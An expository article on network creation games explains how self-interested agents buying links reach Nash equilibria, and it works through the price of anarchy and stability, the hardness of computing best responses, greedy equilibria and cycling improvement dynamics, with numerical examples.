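# Nash equilibria in network creation games: how self-interested agents build a shared network

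## The game, its origin and the terms needed to study it

A network creation game is a mathematical model of a network that its members build themselves, without a central planner. Each member buys links to other members at a fixed price and wants to be close to everyone else. Fabrikant, Luthra, Maneva, Papadimitriou and Shenker introduced the model in "On a network creation game", which they presented in 2003 at PODC, a conference on distributed computing. They had in mind the internet, which consists of separate networks called autonomous systems. Internet providers, companies and universities run these networks, and each operator decides for itself where to connect. The paper asked how much worse a network built by self-interested operators would be than one a planner designed for all of them, counting both the total money spent on links and the lengths of the routes.

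Tardos and Wexler (2007), in *Network Formation Games and the Potential Function Method*, call it surprising that networks such as the internet work as efficiently as they do, given how many competing parties build and run them. There are good reasons to expect inefficiency. Operators may build too few links, because a link that one operator pays for also creates a shortcut for others who pay nothing. They may also build links that a planner would have left out, because no single operator can rearrange the network alone.

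### Agents, links and costs

The players are n agents, each of which is a node of the network. *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games* (Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2012) sets out a formal version of the game. In it, agent i's strategy is the set s_i of other agents to which it buys links. Every link has the same price, α. Two agents are linked if either of them bought the link, and any agent may route over it, whoever paid.

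The distance d(i, j) between two agents is the number of links on the shortest path between them, or infinity if no path exists. Agent i then has the cost

c_i = α · |s_i| + Σ_j d(i, j),

where |s_i| is the number of links that i buys and the sum runs over all agents. The sum is the agent's distance cost. In the other common version of the game an agent minds only its farthest partner, and the largest distance takes the place of the sum. *Greedy Selfish Network Creation* (2012) gives both formulas side by side. They define the sum game and the max game, and "the game" without further qualification means the sum game.

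The link price α sets how much distance a link must save to be worth buying. At α = 3, an agent gains from an extra link only if the link shortens its distances to the other agents by more than 3 steps in total. One link can bring an agent closer to many others at once, so whether a given α is high or low depends on the number of agents, n. Demaine and colleagues point out that dividing an agent's cost by n turns the sum of distances into an average and the link price into α/n. They consider α close to n perhaps the most interesting range, because a link then costs about as much as one step of average distance.

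A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own links. Each agent is then playing a best response, a set of links that minimises its cost given what the others have bought. The resulting network is called a stable network. Only pure strategies count here, so agents do not pick their links at random. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues make the same restriction for a related game in *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents*, arguing that nobody building a large network would realistically randomise.

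*An Improved Bound for the Tree Conjecture in Network Creation Games* (2021) notes that a stable network is connected. In a disconnected network every agent has an infinite cost, and any agent could make its own cost finite by buying links to all the others. Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues (2020) observe in *Geometric Network Creation Games* that if both ends paid for the same link, either could stop paying and still use it, so a stable network contains no such link.

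The social cost of a network is the sum of all the agents' costs. When each link has a single payer, this equals α times the number of links plus the sum of the distances between agents, with each pair counted twice, once for each agent. The social optimum is the network with the lowest social cost. Which of the two agents pays for a link does not affect the social cost, but it can affect stability, because only the payer can drop the link.

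Two ratios compare stable networks with the social optimum. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by that of the optimum. The price of stability uses the best Nash equilibrium instead. A price of anarchy of 1.5 would mean that self-interested agents can get stuck in a network that costs 50% more than the optimum. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues explain when to use each ratio in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. If nothing coordinates the agents, the price of anarchy is the natural measure. If a designer can propose a network but not impose it, the price of stability measures the best proposal from which no agent will defect.

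### Five choices that define a family of games

Researchers have since changed almost every rule of the 2003 game. Most variants differ from it in one or more of five choices.

| Choice | The game of 2003 | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which links are on offer | a link between any two agents | only certain pairs |
| How long a link is | always one | a length for each pair, such as the distance between two towns |
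| How distance enters an agent's cost | the sum of distances to all agents | the largest distance |
| Who pays | the buyer, in full | both ends |
| Whose consent a link needs | nobody's but the buyer's | both ends' |

Bilò and colleagues handle the first two rows with a host graph, which lists every possible link and its length. An agent that buys a link of length w pays α · w for it, and the distance between two agents is the total length of the shortest path. If every length is one, the result is the 2003 game. A link of infinite length cannot be bought. The host graph can therefore model fibre-optic cables, whose price grows with their length, and networks in which some pairs of agents cannot link directly.

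The last two rows often change together. In the bilateral game that Demaine and colleagues analyse alongside the original, a link exists only if both agents ask for it, and each of them pays α. The Nash equilibrium is of little use in this game. If nobody asks for a link, no agent can create one alone, so the empty network is an equilibrium even though every agent's cost is infinite.

### A cycle of five agents

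To illustrate how the definitions work together, suppose five agents, numbered 1 to 5, form a cycle. Each buys one link to the next, and agent 5 buys a link to agent 1. To check whether this network is stable, we hold the other four agents' purchases fixed and consider agent 1's options. Agent 1 stays linked to agent 5 whatever it does, because agent 5 pays for that link.

| Links agent 1 buys | A best way to place them | Distances to the other four | Cost of agent 1 |
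|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |
| one | to agent 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | α + 6 |
| two | to agents 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 2α + 5 |
| three | to agents 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3α + 4 |

A fourth link could only duplicate the one from agent 5. Agent 1's cost is currently α + 6. Buying nothing is no better if α + 6 ≤ 10, so when α ≤ 4. Buying two links is no better if α + 6 ≤ 2α + 5, so when α ≥ 1, and comparing with three links gives the same condition. All five agents are in the same position, so the cycle is a stable network for every α from 1 to 4.

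When α = 3, each agent in the cycle has a cost of 3 + 6 = 9, so the social cost is 45. A planner could instead use a star, in which one central agent is linked to each of the other four. The four links cost 12 in total. The central agent has a distance cost of 4. Each outer agent is one step from the centre and two steps from each of the other three outer agents, so its distance cost is 7. The social cost is therefore 12 + 4 + 28 = 44. Fabrikant and co-authors proved that a star has the lowest possible social cost whenever α is at least 2, so the cycle's social cost is 45/44 of the optimum, or about 2% above it.

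The agents have no easy way to collect that saving. If each outer agent of the star buys its own link, the outer agents have a cost of 10 each and the centre has a cost of 4. Compared with the cycle, the centre gains 5 and the four others lose 1 each, so four of the five agents would vote for the cycle even though its total cost is higher. The star is also stable at α = 3. An outer agent that dropped its only link would cut itself off, and an additional link to another outer agent would cost 3 and save 1. With five agents and α = 3, the price of stability is therefore exactly 1, and the price of anarchy is at least 45/44.

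The same stable network can have too many links or too few, depending on the price of a link, α. At α = 3, the cycle has one more link than the planner would build. At α = 1, the cycle is still stable but has too few links. It costs 35, while the complete network, which links all ten pairs, costs 30. At α = 2, the cycle, the star and the complete network all cost 40.

The cycle also allows an exact measure of free-riding. Removing one link turns the cycle into a path and raises the sum of all agents' distances from 30 to 40. Of the extra 10, the agent that bought the link bears 4, the agent at its other end bears 4, and their two neighbours bear 1 each. The link is therefore worth 10 to the group but only 4 to its buyer. At any α between 4 and 10, the buyer will drop the link, although the group would be better off keeping it.

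### Why this model for unplanned networks

Demaine and colleagues describe how older work on network planning tended to treat building a network and using it as separate problems. In network design, one looks for the cheapest set of links that meets some requirement, such as connecting given points, and ignores the cost of using them. In routing, one takes the network as given and looks for good paths through it. The 2003 game combines both costs in one formula, and the agents who bear them make the decisions. Melnichenko (2022), in *Selfish Creation of Realistic Networks*, adds that most studies of networks assume a central authority that knows the whole network and can change any part of it. No such authority exists for the internet or for a circle of acquaintances.

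The game is also attractive because it is simple. Its only parameter besides the number of agents is α, so a researcher can increase α from zero and see how the stable networks and the social cost change. Bilò and colleagues say that almost all later models build on the game because of this simplicity.

The game's simplicity makes it less realistic, and researchers disagree about how well it fits the internet, which motivated it. Anshelevich and colleagues think the 2003 game suits social networks extremely well but communication networks less so. They argue that an internet operator does not correspond to a single node and may own or help to pay for links anywhere in the network. Bilò and colleagues find it natural to count steps in a social network, and also between autonomous systems, where each step is a passage from one operator's network to another's. They object to counting steps when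 the links are physical cables of different lengths. The two views are compatible if the game is taken to model which operators connect to each other and to ignore where the cables run. Even then, the formula assumes that every agent cares equally about reaching every other, which no real operator does.

### Earlier models in economics, and network design games

Economists had been studying networks of self-interested agents for some time before 2003. Melnichenko traces the idea to work by Roger Myerson in 1977 and describes the 2003 game as a simplified variant of a model by Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*. In the symmetric form of their connections model, an agent receives a benefit δ^t from every agent t links away, where δ lies between 0 and 1, so that distant contacts are worth less. It pays c for each of its own links. A new link needs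 the consent of both ends, and either end can cut it. Jackson and Wolinsky call a network pairwise stable if no agent gains by cutting one of its links and no two unlinked agents would agree to add one. (They agree if one of them gains and the other at least does not lose.)

They were already interested in the conflict between stability and what is best for the group, and they remark that a circle of five agents can illustrate it. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, each agent's two direct contacts and two contacts at distance two give it 1 + 0.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, for a group total of 2.0. Cutting a link would leave an agent with about 0.39, so the circle is stable. A star would be worth 2.6 to the group, but it is not stable because its centre loses 0.55 and gains only 0.5 from each link.

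The five-agent star is easier to sustain under the 2003 rules because an outer agent can buy its own link to the centre, without the centre's consent and at no cost to it. Even if the centre paid for the links, it would not cut them, because losing contact with any agent would make its cost infinite. In the connections model, by contrast, an unreachable agent merely contributes nothing, and when links are expensive enough the best network has no links.

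The rule that one side pays also came from economics. In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (2000), Bala and Goyal let only the agent who initiates a link bear its cost. Each agent can then act alone, so network formation becomes a noncooperative game and Nash equilibrium a natural notion of stability. In their model too, agents seek access to benefits that others hold, and links may pass these benefits on with some loss or delay. According to *Selfish Creation of Social Networks* (2021), agents in Bala and Goyal's work care about how many others they can reach, while agents in the 2003 game care about how central they are. Bala and Goyal found that, in a variety of circumstances, the process settles rapidly on simple networks such as a wheel or a star, which are often socially efficient. Fabrikant and co-authors kept the payment rule and added the worst-case ratio, a measure from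 computer science, to quantify the loss when the network is inefficient.

Computer scientists developed network design games at about the same time as the 2003 game, but the two are less alike than their names suggest. In a network design game, each player has certain points in a given graph, called its terminals, and wants to connect them as cheaply as possible, rather than being a node itself. Anshelevich and colleagues study two versions. In their connection game, players offer contributions towards any link in the graph, and a link is built once the offers cover its cost. In the second version, from *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, the players who use a link split its cost equally.

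When players split the cost of each link equally, the price of anarchy can be much larger than the price of stability. Suppose k players all want to connect the same two points, and can use either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k. If they all use the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to switch, and the group pays k times what it needs to. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy in this example is k and the price of stability is 1. With equal splitting, the price of stability is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k on any graph.

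Players in these two games do not care how long their connecting path is, which changes which networks can be stable. Anshelevich and colleagues show that a stable network in the connection game never contains a cycle, because anyone paying for a link on a cycle could stop and every terminal would remain connected. In the 2003 game, an agent who dropped such a link would lose a shortcut. The cycle of five is stable at α = 3 because the shortcut reduces the agent's total distance by 4, which is more than the link's price.

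## The cheapest network and the simplest stable ones

The five-agent example compared three networks. To find the cheapest network for any number of agents, we need a lower bound on the social cost of every network, which we can get from a short count of distances.

### A lower bound on social cost

Take a connected network with n agents and m links, each with a single payer. Its social cost is αm plus the sum of n(n − 1) distances, two for each pair. Every link accounts for two distances of exactly 1. The other n(n − 1) − 2m distances belong to pairs without a link, so each of them is at least 2. Therefore

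social cost ≥ αm + 2m + 2(n(n − 1) − 2m) = 2n(n − 1) + (α − 2)m.

The bound is exact when the network's diameter, the largest distance between any two agents, is at most 2. Among such networks, the social cost depends only on the number of links, not on their arrangement. At α = 2 the number of links also drops out of the formula, so the three five-agent networks cost the same.

When α is below 2, every extra link lowers the bound by 2 − α. The complete network has all n(n − 1)/2 possible links and meets the bound, so it is the social optimum, at a cost of n(n − 1)(1 + α/2). When α is above 2, every extra link raises the bound, so the best network has only the n − 1 links needed to connect it. The star has n − 1 links and a diameter of 2, so it meets the bound and is the optimum, at a cost of (n − 1)(2n − 2 + α).

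In the slides for their talk *On a Network Creation Game*, Fabrikant and co-authors describe the social optimum as "what a benevolent dictator would do" and warn that an individual agent may dislike it. Its low total cost does not by itself show that agents would leave it unchanged.

### When the complete network is stable

An agent in the complete network has no links to add, so it can only drop some. If it drops k of the links it pays for and still has at least one neighbour, it saves kα, but its distance to k agents rises from 1 to 2. Dropping links therefore lowers its total cost only when α > 1. An agent that dropped its last connection would have an infinite cost. With three or more agents, the complete network is stable exactly when α ≤ 1.

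Below α = 1, the complete network is also the only stable one. If a link were missing, either of the two agents could buy it for less than 1 and save at least 1 in distance. Graham, Hamilton and colleagues (2016), in *Anarchy Is Free in Network Creation*, call the problem trivial in this range because self-interested agents build the same network a planner would.

### When the star is stable

The centre of a star is already linked to every other agent, so it cannot shorten any distance. If it drops a link it pays for, an outer agent loses its only connection, and the centre's cost becomes infinite. The centre therefore never gains by changing its links, whatever the price of a link.

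An outer agent has more options. Suppose first that it stays linked to the centre and buys k more links. Each new link leads to another outer agent and shortens only the distance to that agent, from 2 to 1, because everyone was already within two steps. The agent pays kα and saves k, so it gains nothing if α ≥ 1.

If the outer agent pays for its own link to the centre, it can also replace that link. Say it buys links to k other outer agents instead. Those k agents are now at distance 1, the centre is at distance 2 and the remaining n − 2 − k outer agents are at distance 3. Compared with its old position, the agent's cost changes by

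(k − 1)α + n − 1 − 2k.

When α ≥ 1, this change is at least n − 2 − k. There are only n − 2 other outer agents, so k is at most n − 2 and the change is never negative. The star is therefore stable at every link price of 1 or more.

This argument holds whether the centre or the outer agent pays for each of the n − 1 links, so every combination is stable. The combinations divide the social cost very differently, though. With ten agents and α = 5, every such star has a social cost of 207. If the outer agents pay for all the links, the centre has a cost of 9 and each outer agent a cost of 22. If the centre pays for them all, its cost is 54 and each outer agent's is 17.

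A centre that pays 45 for links keeps them only because losing contact with any agent would have an infinite cost. Fabrikant and co-authors call this "perfect blackmail" in their slides and suggest, as an extension, a large but finite penalty for disconnection. Who owns the links would then affect stability as well as fairness. The centre would lose contact with only one agent by dropping a link, whereas an outer agent that dropped its link would lose contact with all the others, so the centre would be the first to stop paying as α rises.

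### Link prices between 1 and 2

For α between 1 and 2, the star is stable but costs more than the complete network, which is the cheapest but not stable. Finding the price of anarchy in this range requires knowing which other networks are stable.

If two agents were three or more steps apart, either could buy a link to the other. It would pay less than 2 and save at least 2. So every stable network in this range has a diameter of at most 2, and the lower bound gives its social cost exactly, as 2n(n − 1) − (2 − α)m. The fewer links it has, the more it costs. No connected network has fewer than n − 1 links, so the star is the worst stable network. Dividing its cost by that of the complete network gives

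price of anarchy = (4n − 4 + 2α) / (n(2 + α)).

For a large number of agents, this ratio approaches 4/(2 + α), the form Graham and colleagues give. This limit falls from 4/3 near α = 1 to 1 at α = 2. With finitely many agents, the ratio is always below 4/3. *Local Connection Game* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Rome Tor Vergata, gives (4n − 2)/(3n) as the value the ratio approaches when α falls to 1.

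With ten agents and α = 1.5, the complete network has the lowest possible cost. It has 45 links and costs 180 − 0.5 · 45 = 157.5. The star is the worst stable network, with 9 links and a cost of 180 − 0.5 · 9 = 175.5. The price of anarchy is therefore 175.5/157.5, or about 1.11.

At α = 1, a much larger set of networks is stable. In *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games*, Janus and de Keijzer (2017) prove that a network is stable at this price if and only if its diameter is at most 2 and no link is paid for by both of its agents. Their proof splits an agent's cost into one part for each partner. A partner who pays for the link contributes at least 1, the distance between them. Any other partner contributes at least 2, either as a link price of 1 plus a distance of 1, or as a distance of 2 without a link. When both conditions hold, every part is at its minimum,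 so no agent can do better. The complete network and every network of diameter 2, including the star, are therefore stable if no link is paid for twice, although they differ in social cost.

### Why agents leave out worthwhile links

In the ten-agent star at α = 1.5, a link between two outer agents would bring each of them one step closer to the other. The link would cost 1.5 and save the group 2, but the agent who bought it would save only 1. The other agent would save 1 without paying anything. Economists call this an externality, an effect on someone who takes no part in the decision. The star is missing 36 such links, each of which would make the group better off by 0.5, and together they account for the whole difference of 18 in total cost between the star and the complete network.

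The same externality makes the complete network unstable. An agent that drops a link saves 1.5 and adds 1 to its own distance cost, so it gains 0.5. But this also adds 1 to the distance cost of the agent at the other end, so the group loses 0.5.

When a new link brings its buyer closer to another agent, that agent also gets closer to the buyer by the same amount. The buyer therefore receives at most half of the total reduction in distance. It receives exactly half in a network of diameter 2, but can receive less in other networks, where the link may also shorten routes between other agents.

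An agent who gains by adding a link therefore always makes the group better off too. This holds even for the cycle of five agents at α = 3, which has one more link than the optimum. The fifth link is worth its price given where the other four links are, and the group can drop it without loss only if several agents rearrange their links at once.

### The price of stability

| Link price | Social optimum | Is it stable? | Price of stability |
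|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | complete network | yes, and nothing else is | 1 |
| exactly 1 | complete network | yes, as is every network of diameter 2 | 1 |
| between 1 and 2 | complete network | no | above 1, and close to 4/(2 + α) for large n |
| 2 or more | star | yes | 1 |

Only the third row, where a link costs between 1 and 2, needs more explanation. *Local Connection Game* uses the star to show that the price of stability in this range is at most 4/3. But the star is the worst stable network here, so one might hope for a much better one.

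A network with two hubs, in which every other agent buys a link to both, can cost less than the star. It is stable with five or more agents. An outer agent that dropped one hub would save α but be three steps from that hub, adding 2 to its total distance. A third link would cost α and reduce its total distance by 1. Replacing both links with a single link to another outer agent would leave it three steps from the remaining outer agents. For ten agents at α = 1.5, the two-hub network has 16 links and costs 172, compared with 175.5 for the star. The price of stability for these values is therefore at most 172/157.5, or about 1.09.

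For large n, no stable network is much cheaper than the star. Once an agent is within two steps of everyone, an extra link costs it α and saves it only 1, so agents buy no more links than they need to stay that close, and they do not need many. For link prices above 2, Graham and colleagues argue that if every agent has more than √(n log n) neighbours, an agent that replaces its purchases with √(n log n) random links has a positive probability of being within two steps of everyone. Some choice of that many links must therefore put the agent within two steps of everyone.

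If instead some agent has at most √(n log n) neighbours, every remaining agent is linked to at least one of them, because the diameter is 2. Any agent outside this group can therefore come within two steps of everyone by buying links to its members. Even if each agent inside the group buys links to the whole network, the total is at most about 2n√(n log n). In both cases, the number of links becomes a vanishing fraction of the n(n − 1)/2 in the complete network. The social cost of every stable network is then close to 2n², and the price of stability approaches the same limit as the price of anarchy, 4/(2 + α).

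The price of stability therefore jumps at α = 1. A planner can propose the complete network when α is exactly 1, and nobody will defect. When α is slightly higher, the best stable network for a large group costs almost a third more than the optimum.

### Agreements, and the problem of choosing a centre

Agents could try to avoid this loss by acting together. A strong equilibrium is a set of choices from which no group of agents can deviate in a way that makes every member better off. Janus and de Keijzer show that the star is not a strong equilibrium when α is below 2 and there are at least three outer agents. Three of these agents can form a triangle by each buying a link to the next. Each pays α for one link but becomes one step closer to two others, so each gains 2 − α.

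At α = 1.5 that is a gain of 0.5 per agent, but the agreement is unstable because any of the three can then drop the link it bought, saving 1.5 and losing 1, while still using a link that someone else bought. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2008) found that strong equilibria always exist except in a well-defined set of cases, including every game with five or more agents and α strictly between 1 and 2.

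At α = 1, the worst equilibrium does cost less when agents can act in groups. Janus and de Keijzer calculate that for five or more agents, the worst strong equilibrium costs (3n + 2)/(3n) times the optimum. For ten agents, that is about 7% above the optimum, compared with about 27% for the star, the worst ordinary Nash equilibrium.

From α = 2 upwards the star is both cheapest and stable, and Janus and de Keijzer prove that it is a strong equilibrium whoever pays for the links. A price of stability of 1 means only that agents already in a star would stay in it, and does not show how they could form one. Any of the n agents could be the centre and either end could pay for each link, so there are n · 2^(n−1) different stable stars, or 5,120 for ten agents. The agents also disagree about which star they prefer. At α = 5 everyone would like to be the centre if the others paid for the links, but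 nobody would like to be the centre and pay for them all.

A game with a cheap equilibrium can also have more expensive ones, as the cycle of five agents at α = 3 shows. Whether agents reach a star depends on where they start and how they revise their links.

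## How an agent chooses its links, and whether the choices settle

An agent in the 2003 game may buy links to any set of other agents. With five agents it has 16 sets to choose from, few enough to compare by hand. With 100 agents it has 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. A long list of options need not make a problem hard, since there may be a shortcut to the best one. Fabrikant and co-authors proved that a shortcut which always works is very unlikely to exist, because finding a best response is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems, many of which have defeated every attempt so far. ("Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

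### Why a best response is hard to find

The proof shows that anyone who could compute best responses could also find a smallest dominating set of a graph, a problem already known to be NP-hard. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every node outside the set is adjacent to a node in it.

A newcomer joins a network of N agents, which can form any graph, and each link costs between 1 and 2. None of the agents has bought a link to the newcomer, so it must buy its own.

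As we saw for stable networks at these prices, a direct link to anyone three or more steps away saves more than it costs. After a best response, every agent is therefore one or two steps away from the newcomer. An agent two steps away is adjacent to one of the newcomer's partners, so the partners form a dominating set. If there are k of them, the newcomer's cost is

αk + k + 2(N − k) = 2N + (α − 1)k.

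Because α is above 1, each additional partner raises this cost. The best response is therefore to link to a smallest dominating set.

If the existing network is a path of six agents and α = 1.5, a newcomer minimizes its cost by linking to the second and fifth agents, for a total of 13. With a single link to the third agent, its cost would be 16.5. The best links are easy to find on a path, but no known method finds them quickly in every irregular network of several hundred agents.

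Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner (2015), in *Network Creation Games*, use a variant in which the newcomer starts with links to everybody. Its only sensible changes are deletions, so it never needs to look beyond its direct partners when choosing which links to keep. The best choice is again to link to a smallest dominating set, so the problem stays NP-hard for agents that can change links only in their immediate surroundings.

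NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the proof covers only link prices between 1 and 2. Moderately large cases can be manageable in practice. In *Locality-based Network Creation Games*, Bilò, Gualà and colleagues (2016) computed best responses in the max game for networks of up to 200 agents by reducing the problem to finding a smallest dominating set, the reverse of the reduction in the hardness proof. They remove the agent from the network and guess h, its largest distance to any other agent after it chooses its links. They then link every pair of remaining agents that are at most h − 1 steps apart. A smallest dominating set of this denser graph gives the cheapest set of partners from which the agent can reach everyone within h steps. Agents that already pay for a link to that agent must be in the set, but they add nothing to its cost. Standard optimisation software can often find such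 a set, even though no known method is fast on every graph.

### What agents with limited computation will do

The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that agents notice every profitable change, however complicated. In *Greedy Selfish Network Creation*, Lenzner objects that only "supernatural" agents would find such states when best responses are NP-hard to compute. The definition also assumes that an agent will rebuild all its links for a tiny gain, whereas an internet provider probably prefers to change its network gradually. Bilò and colleagues add that an agent may not even be able to check whether its current links are already a best response.

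A Nash equilibrium remains stable when agents have limited computation, because if no change would help an agent, none of the few changes it can examine will help either. But agents may also stop changing their links in other networks, where an improvement exists and nobody has found it. The worst of these networks can have a higher total cost than the worst Nash equilibrium, so a price of anarchy computed from Nash equilibria alone may understate the loss.

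Lenzner's alternative is the greedy equilibrium, a network in which no agent can lower its cost by adding one link, deleting one of its own links, or swapping one of its own links for another. An agent can check all these changes quickly. With 100 agents there are at most about 2,550, and each only requires the agent to recompute its distances to the others. In a network with n agents and m links, the search takes on the order of n²(n + m) steps.

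In the sum game, an agent that considers one link at a time misses fewer improvements than one might expect. If no single new link benefits the agent, no set of new links does either, because its shortest path to any other agent uses at most one of them. Together, the new links therefore shorten its distances by no more than the sum of what each would achieve alone. Likewise, if no single deletion benefits the agent, no set of deletions does. Links can replace one another, so deleting several at once lengthens distances by at least as much as the single deletions added together. A greedy agent can therefore miss an improvement only if it combines several changes, with links both dropped and added.

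Lenzner proves that every tree in greedy equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the sum game, which gives a fast test of whether a tree is stable. The result is surprising because an agent on a tree can miss a better change by considering only one link at a time. But Lenzner shows that whenever an agent on a tree could gain from a more complicated change, some agent, possibly a different one, could gain by changing a single link, so the tree was not in greedy equilibrium.

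Networks with cycles can be greedy equilibria without being Nash equilibria. An example in *Greedy Selfish Network Creation* has 113 agents and α = 11. An agent u pays for links to ten hubs, which are all linked to one another. Each hub is linked to ten agents of its own, and all 100 of these are also linked to an agent x. Another agent is linked to both u and x. Everyone is within two steps of u, whose cost is 323.

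If u drops one hub, it saves 11, but that hub and its ten customers each move one step further away, so u gains nothing. Adding a link would cost 11 and save 1. But if u drops all ten hubs and links to x instead, its cost falls to 243. The customers stay two steps away, the hubs move to distance three, and u pays for one link instead of ten. A greedy agent cannot reach this arrangement because the natural first step, swapping one hub for x, leaves its cost unchanged. Dropping more hubs lowers its cost only after that swap. In larger versions of this network, the ratio between u's current cost and its best possible cost approaches 3/2.

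The ratio can never exceed 3. Lenzner's proof treats agent u's choice of links as a facility location problem, in which depots must be opened to serve a set of customers. Every other agent is both a customer and a possible depot site. Opening a depot represents having a link to that agent, and it costs α, or nothing if that agent already pays for a link to u. Serving a customer from a depot costs one step plus the distance between the two in the network without u's own links. The total equals u's cost. Arya and co-authors had already proved that if nobody can improve a set of depots by opening, closing or moving one of them, its cost is at most three times the minimum. An agent in a greedy equilibrium therefore cannot reduce its cost to less than a third of its current value, however it changes its links.

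This factor of 3 limits how much a single agent could still gain, but does not by itself limit how much the group loses. Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner show that if no agent can reduce its cost by more than a factor β and α is at least 2, then the social cost is at most β(3 + D) times the optimum, where D is the network's diameter. A greedy equilibrium therefore costs at most 3(3 + D) times the optimum, which is a useful guarantee only if D is small.

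Nothing similar holds in the max game, where an agent may need several new links before its largest distance falls. In a star with 100 agents, an outer agent has 98 others at distance 2. It has to link to all 98 to bring its largest distance down to 1, and the first 97 links don't reduce it. On general networks, the gap between a greedy choice and the best one can grow in proportion to n.

### Improving moves that go round in a circle

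So far we have asked whether agents would stay in a given network. Kawald and Lenzner (2012), in *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation*, ask whether agents would ever reach a network they would stay in. They point out that the internet grew out of the ARPANET through a long series of changes by operators who came and went. They therefore let one agent at a time change its links. Each change must lower that agent's own cost, and the process stops when no agent can make such a change.

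A game has the finite improvement property if every sequence of improving moves ends, whatever the starting network and whoever moves. Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has this property exactly when it has a generalised ordinal potential, a function that assigns a number to every combination of choices and falls whenever an agent makes an improving move. If such a function exists, no sequence can revisit a combination, and since there are only finitely many combinations, every sequence ends. Conversely, if every sequence ends, the length of the longest sequence from each combination is such a function.

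The social cost cannot serve as a potential function, because it can rise when an agent lowers its own cost. This happens when an agent in the cycle of five drops its link at α = 5.

Kawald and Lenzner show that no other function works, using an example with seven agents and a link price α between 7 and 8. The agents start in a path a–b–c–d–e–f–g. Agent g pays for its link to f, agent c pays for its link to b, and agents other than c, f and g pay for the remaining links. At α = 7.5, the starting path has a social cost of 157.

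| Step | Move | Mover's cost before | Mover's cost after | Social cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g swaps its link to f for one to c | 28.5 | 22.5 | 145 |
| 2 | f buys a link to b | 19 | 18.5 | 132.5 |
| 3 | c drops its link to b | 16.5 | 16 | 157 |
| 4 | g swaps its link to c for one to f | 28.5 | 22.5 | 145 |
| 5 | c buys a link to b | 19 | 18.5 | 132.5 |
| 6 | f drops its link to b | 16.5 | 16 | 157 |

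In step 1, g moves from the end of the path to a more central place. That leaves f at the end of a long branch, so f buys a shortcut to b. The shortcut closes a ring of five agents, so c no longer needs its own link to b and drops it. The network is now the path a–b–f–e–d–c–g, with g at the end again. Steps 4 to 6 repeat these moves with c and f swapped. After step 6, the network has the same links as at the start, and the same agents pay for them.

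Each agent gains from its own move, and these gains add up to 14 per round, but other agents lose. When c drops its link in step 3, it saves 7.5 and adds 7 to its own distance cost, while the total of all distances rises by 32.

Every move in the table's cycle is a best response and changes only one link, so neither agents with unlimited computing power nor greedy agents are certain to settle. Brandes and co-authors had found a cycle earlier, but one of its moves was not the mover's best, which left open whether agents that always make their best move would converge.

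The seven agents need not cycle forever. A star is stable at this link price and has a social cost of only 117. Other agents also have improving moves during the cycle. In the starting path, for instance, agent a could buy a link to e for 7.5 and save 10 in distance cost. The cycle continues only if particular agents move at particular steps, and Kawald and Lenzner could not construct a cycle for this game in which only one agent wants to move at each step. A rule about whose turn it is might therefore guarantee convergence, although nobody had proved that any rule does. But if agents can only use the links of the starting path plus b–f and c–g, exactly one agent has exactly one improving move at every step, and no sequence of improving moves from the path ever ends.

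### Where convergence is certain, and what simulations show

If agents start from a tree and can only swap links, every sequence of improving moves ends, because each move lowers the total of all distances. When an agent v swaps a link, removing the old link splits the tree into part A, which contains v, and part B, and the new link rejoins them. Distances within A and within B do not change. Everyone in A reaches B through v, so each of them gains exactly as much as v does. The total therefore falls by twice v's gain times the number of agents in A. In step 1 of the table, g is alone on its side and gains 6, so the social cost falls by 12.

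The total of all distances is thus a potential for swaps on trees. For n agents, it is at most about n³/3 and falls by at least 2 with each move, so the number of moves is at most on the order of n³. Kawald and Lenzner give much smaller limits for the case where the agent with the highest cost always moves first and only the agent who pays for a link may swap it. For an even number of agents above two, the process then takes at most n − 3 moves, or 97 moves for 100 agents.

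The guarantee fails if the network has one link more than a tree, because swaps alone can then cycle. It also fails for trees once agents can buy and delete links as well as swap them. The seven agents above start from a path, which is a tree, and their choices cycle.

Kawald and Lenzner then used simulations to measure how often such cycles occur. They started each run with a random tree, added random links until the network had n, 2n or 4n links, and chose the payer of each link at random. They set α to n/10, n/4, n/2 or n. In each step, one agent made its best single-link change. This agent was either the one with the highest cost among those that could improve, or a random one. They ran 5,000 trials for each combination of settings.

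Kawald and Lenzner ran several million trials and never saw the agents' moves cycle. With n agents, every trial of the sum game took at most 7n steps, and every trial of the max game took fewer than 8n. In the sum game, every final network had a diameter of at most 4, and almost all were stars. In these settings, agents usually reach the social optimum without knowing what it is, even though they disagree about who should be the centre.

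In a typical run of the sum game with many initial links, agents first deleted links that were not worth their price. They then mostly swapped links, moving towards the middle of the network. As distances shrank, many of the remaining links were no longer worth their price, and agents deleted those too. Runs took longer when the initial network had more links or when links were cheaper. Runs of the sum game were shorter when the agent with the highest cost moved first, probably because agents at the edge of the network can shorten many distances with one change. When Kawald and Lenzner started from a path instead of a random network, the number of steps changed by at most about a factor of two.

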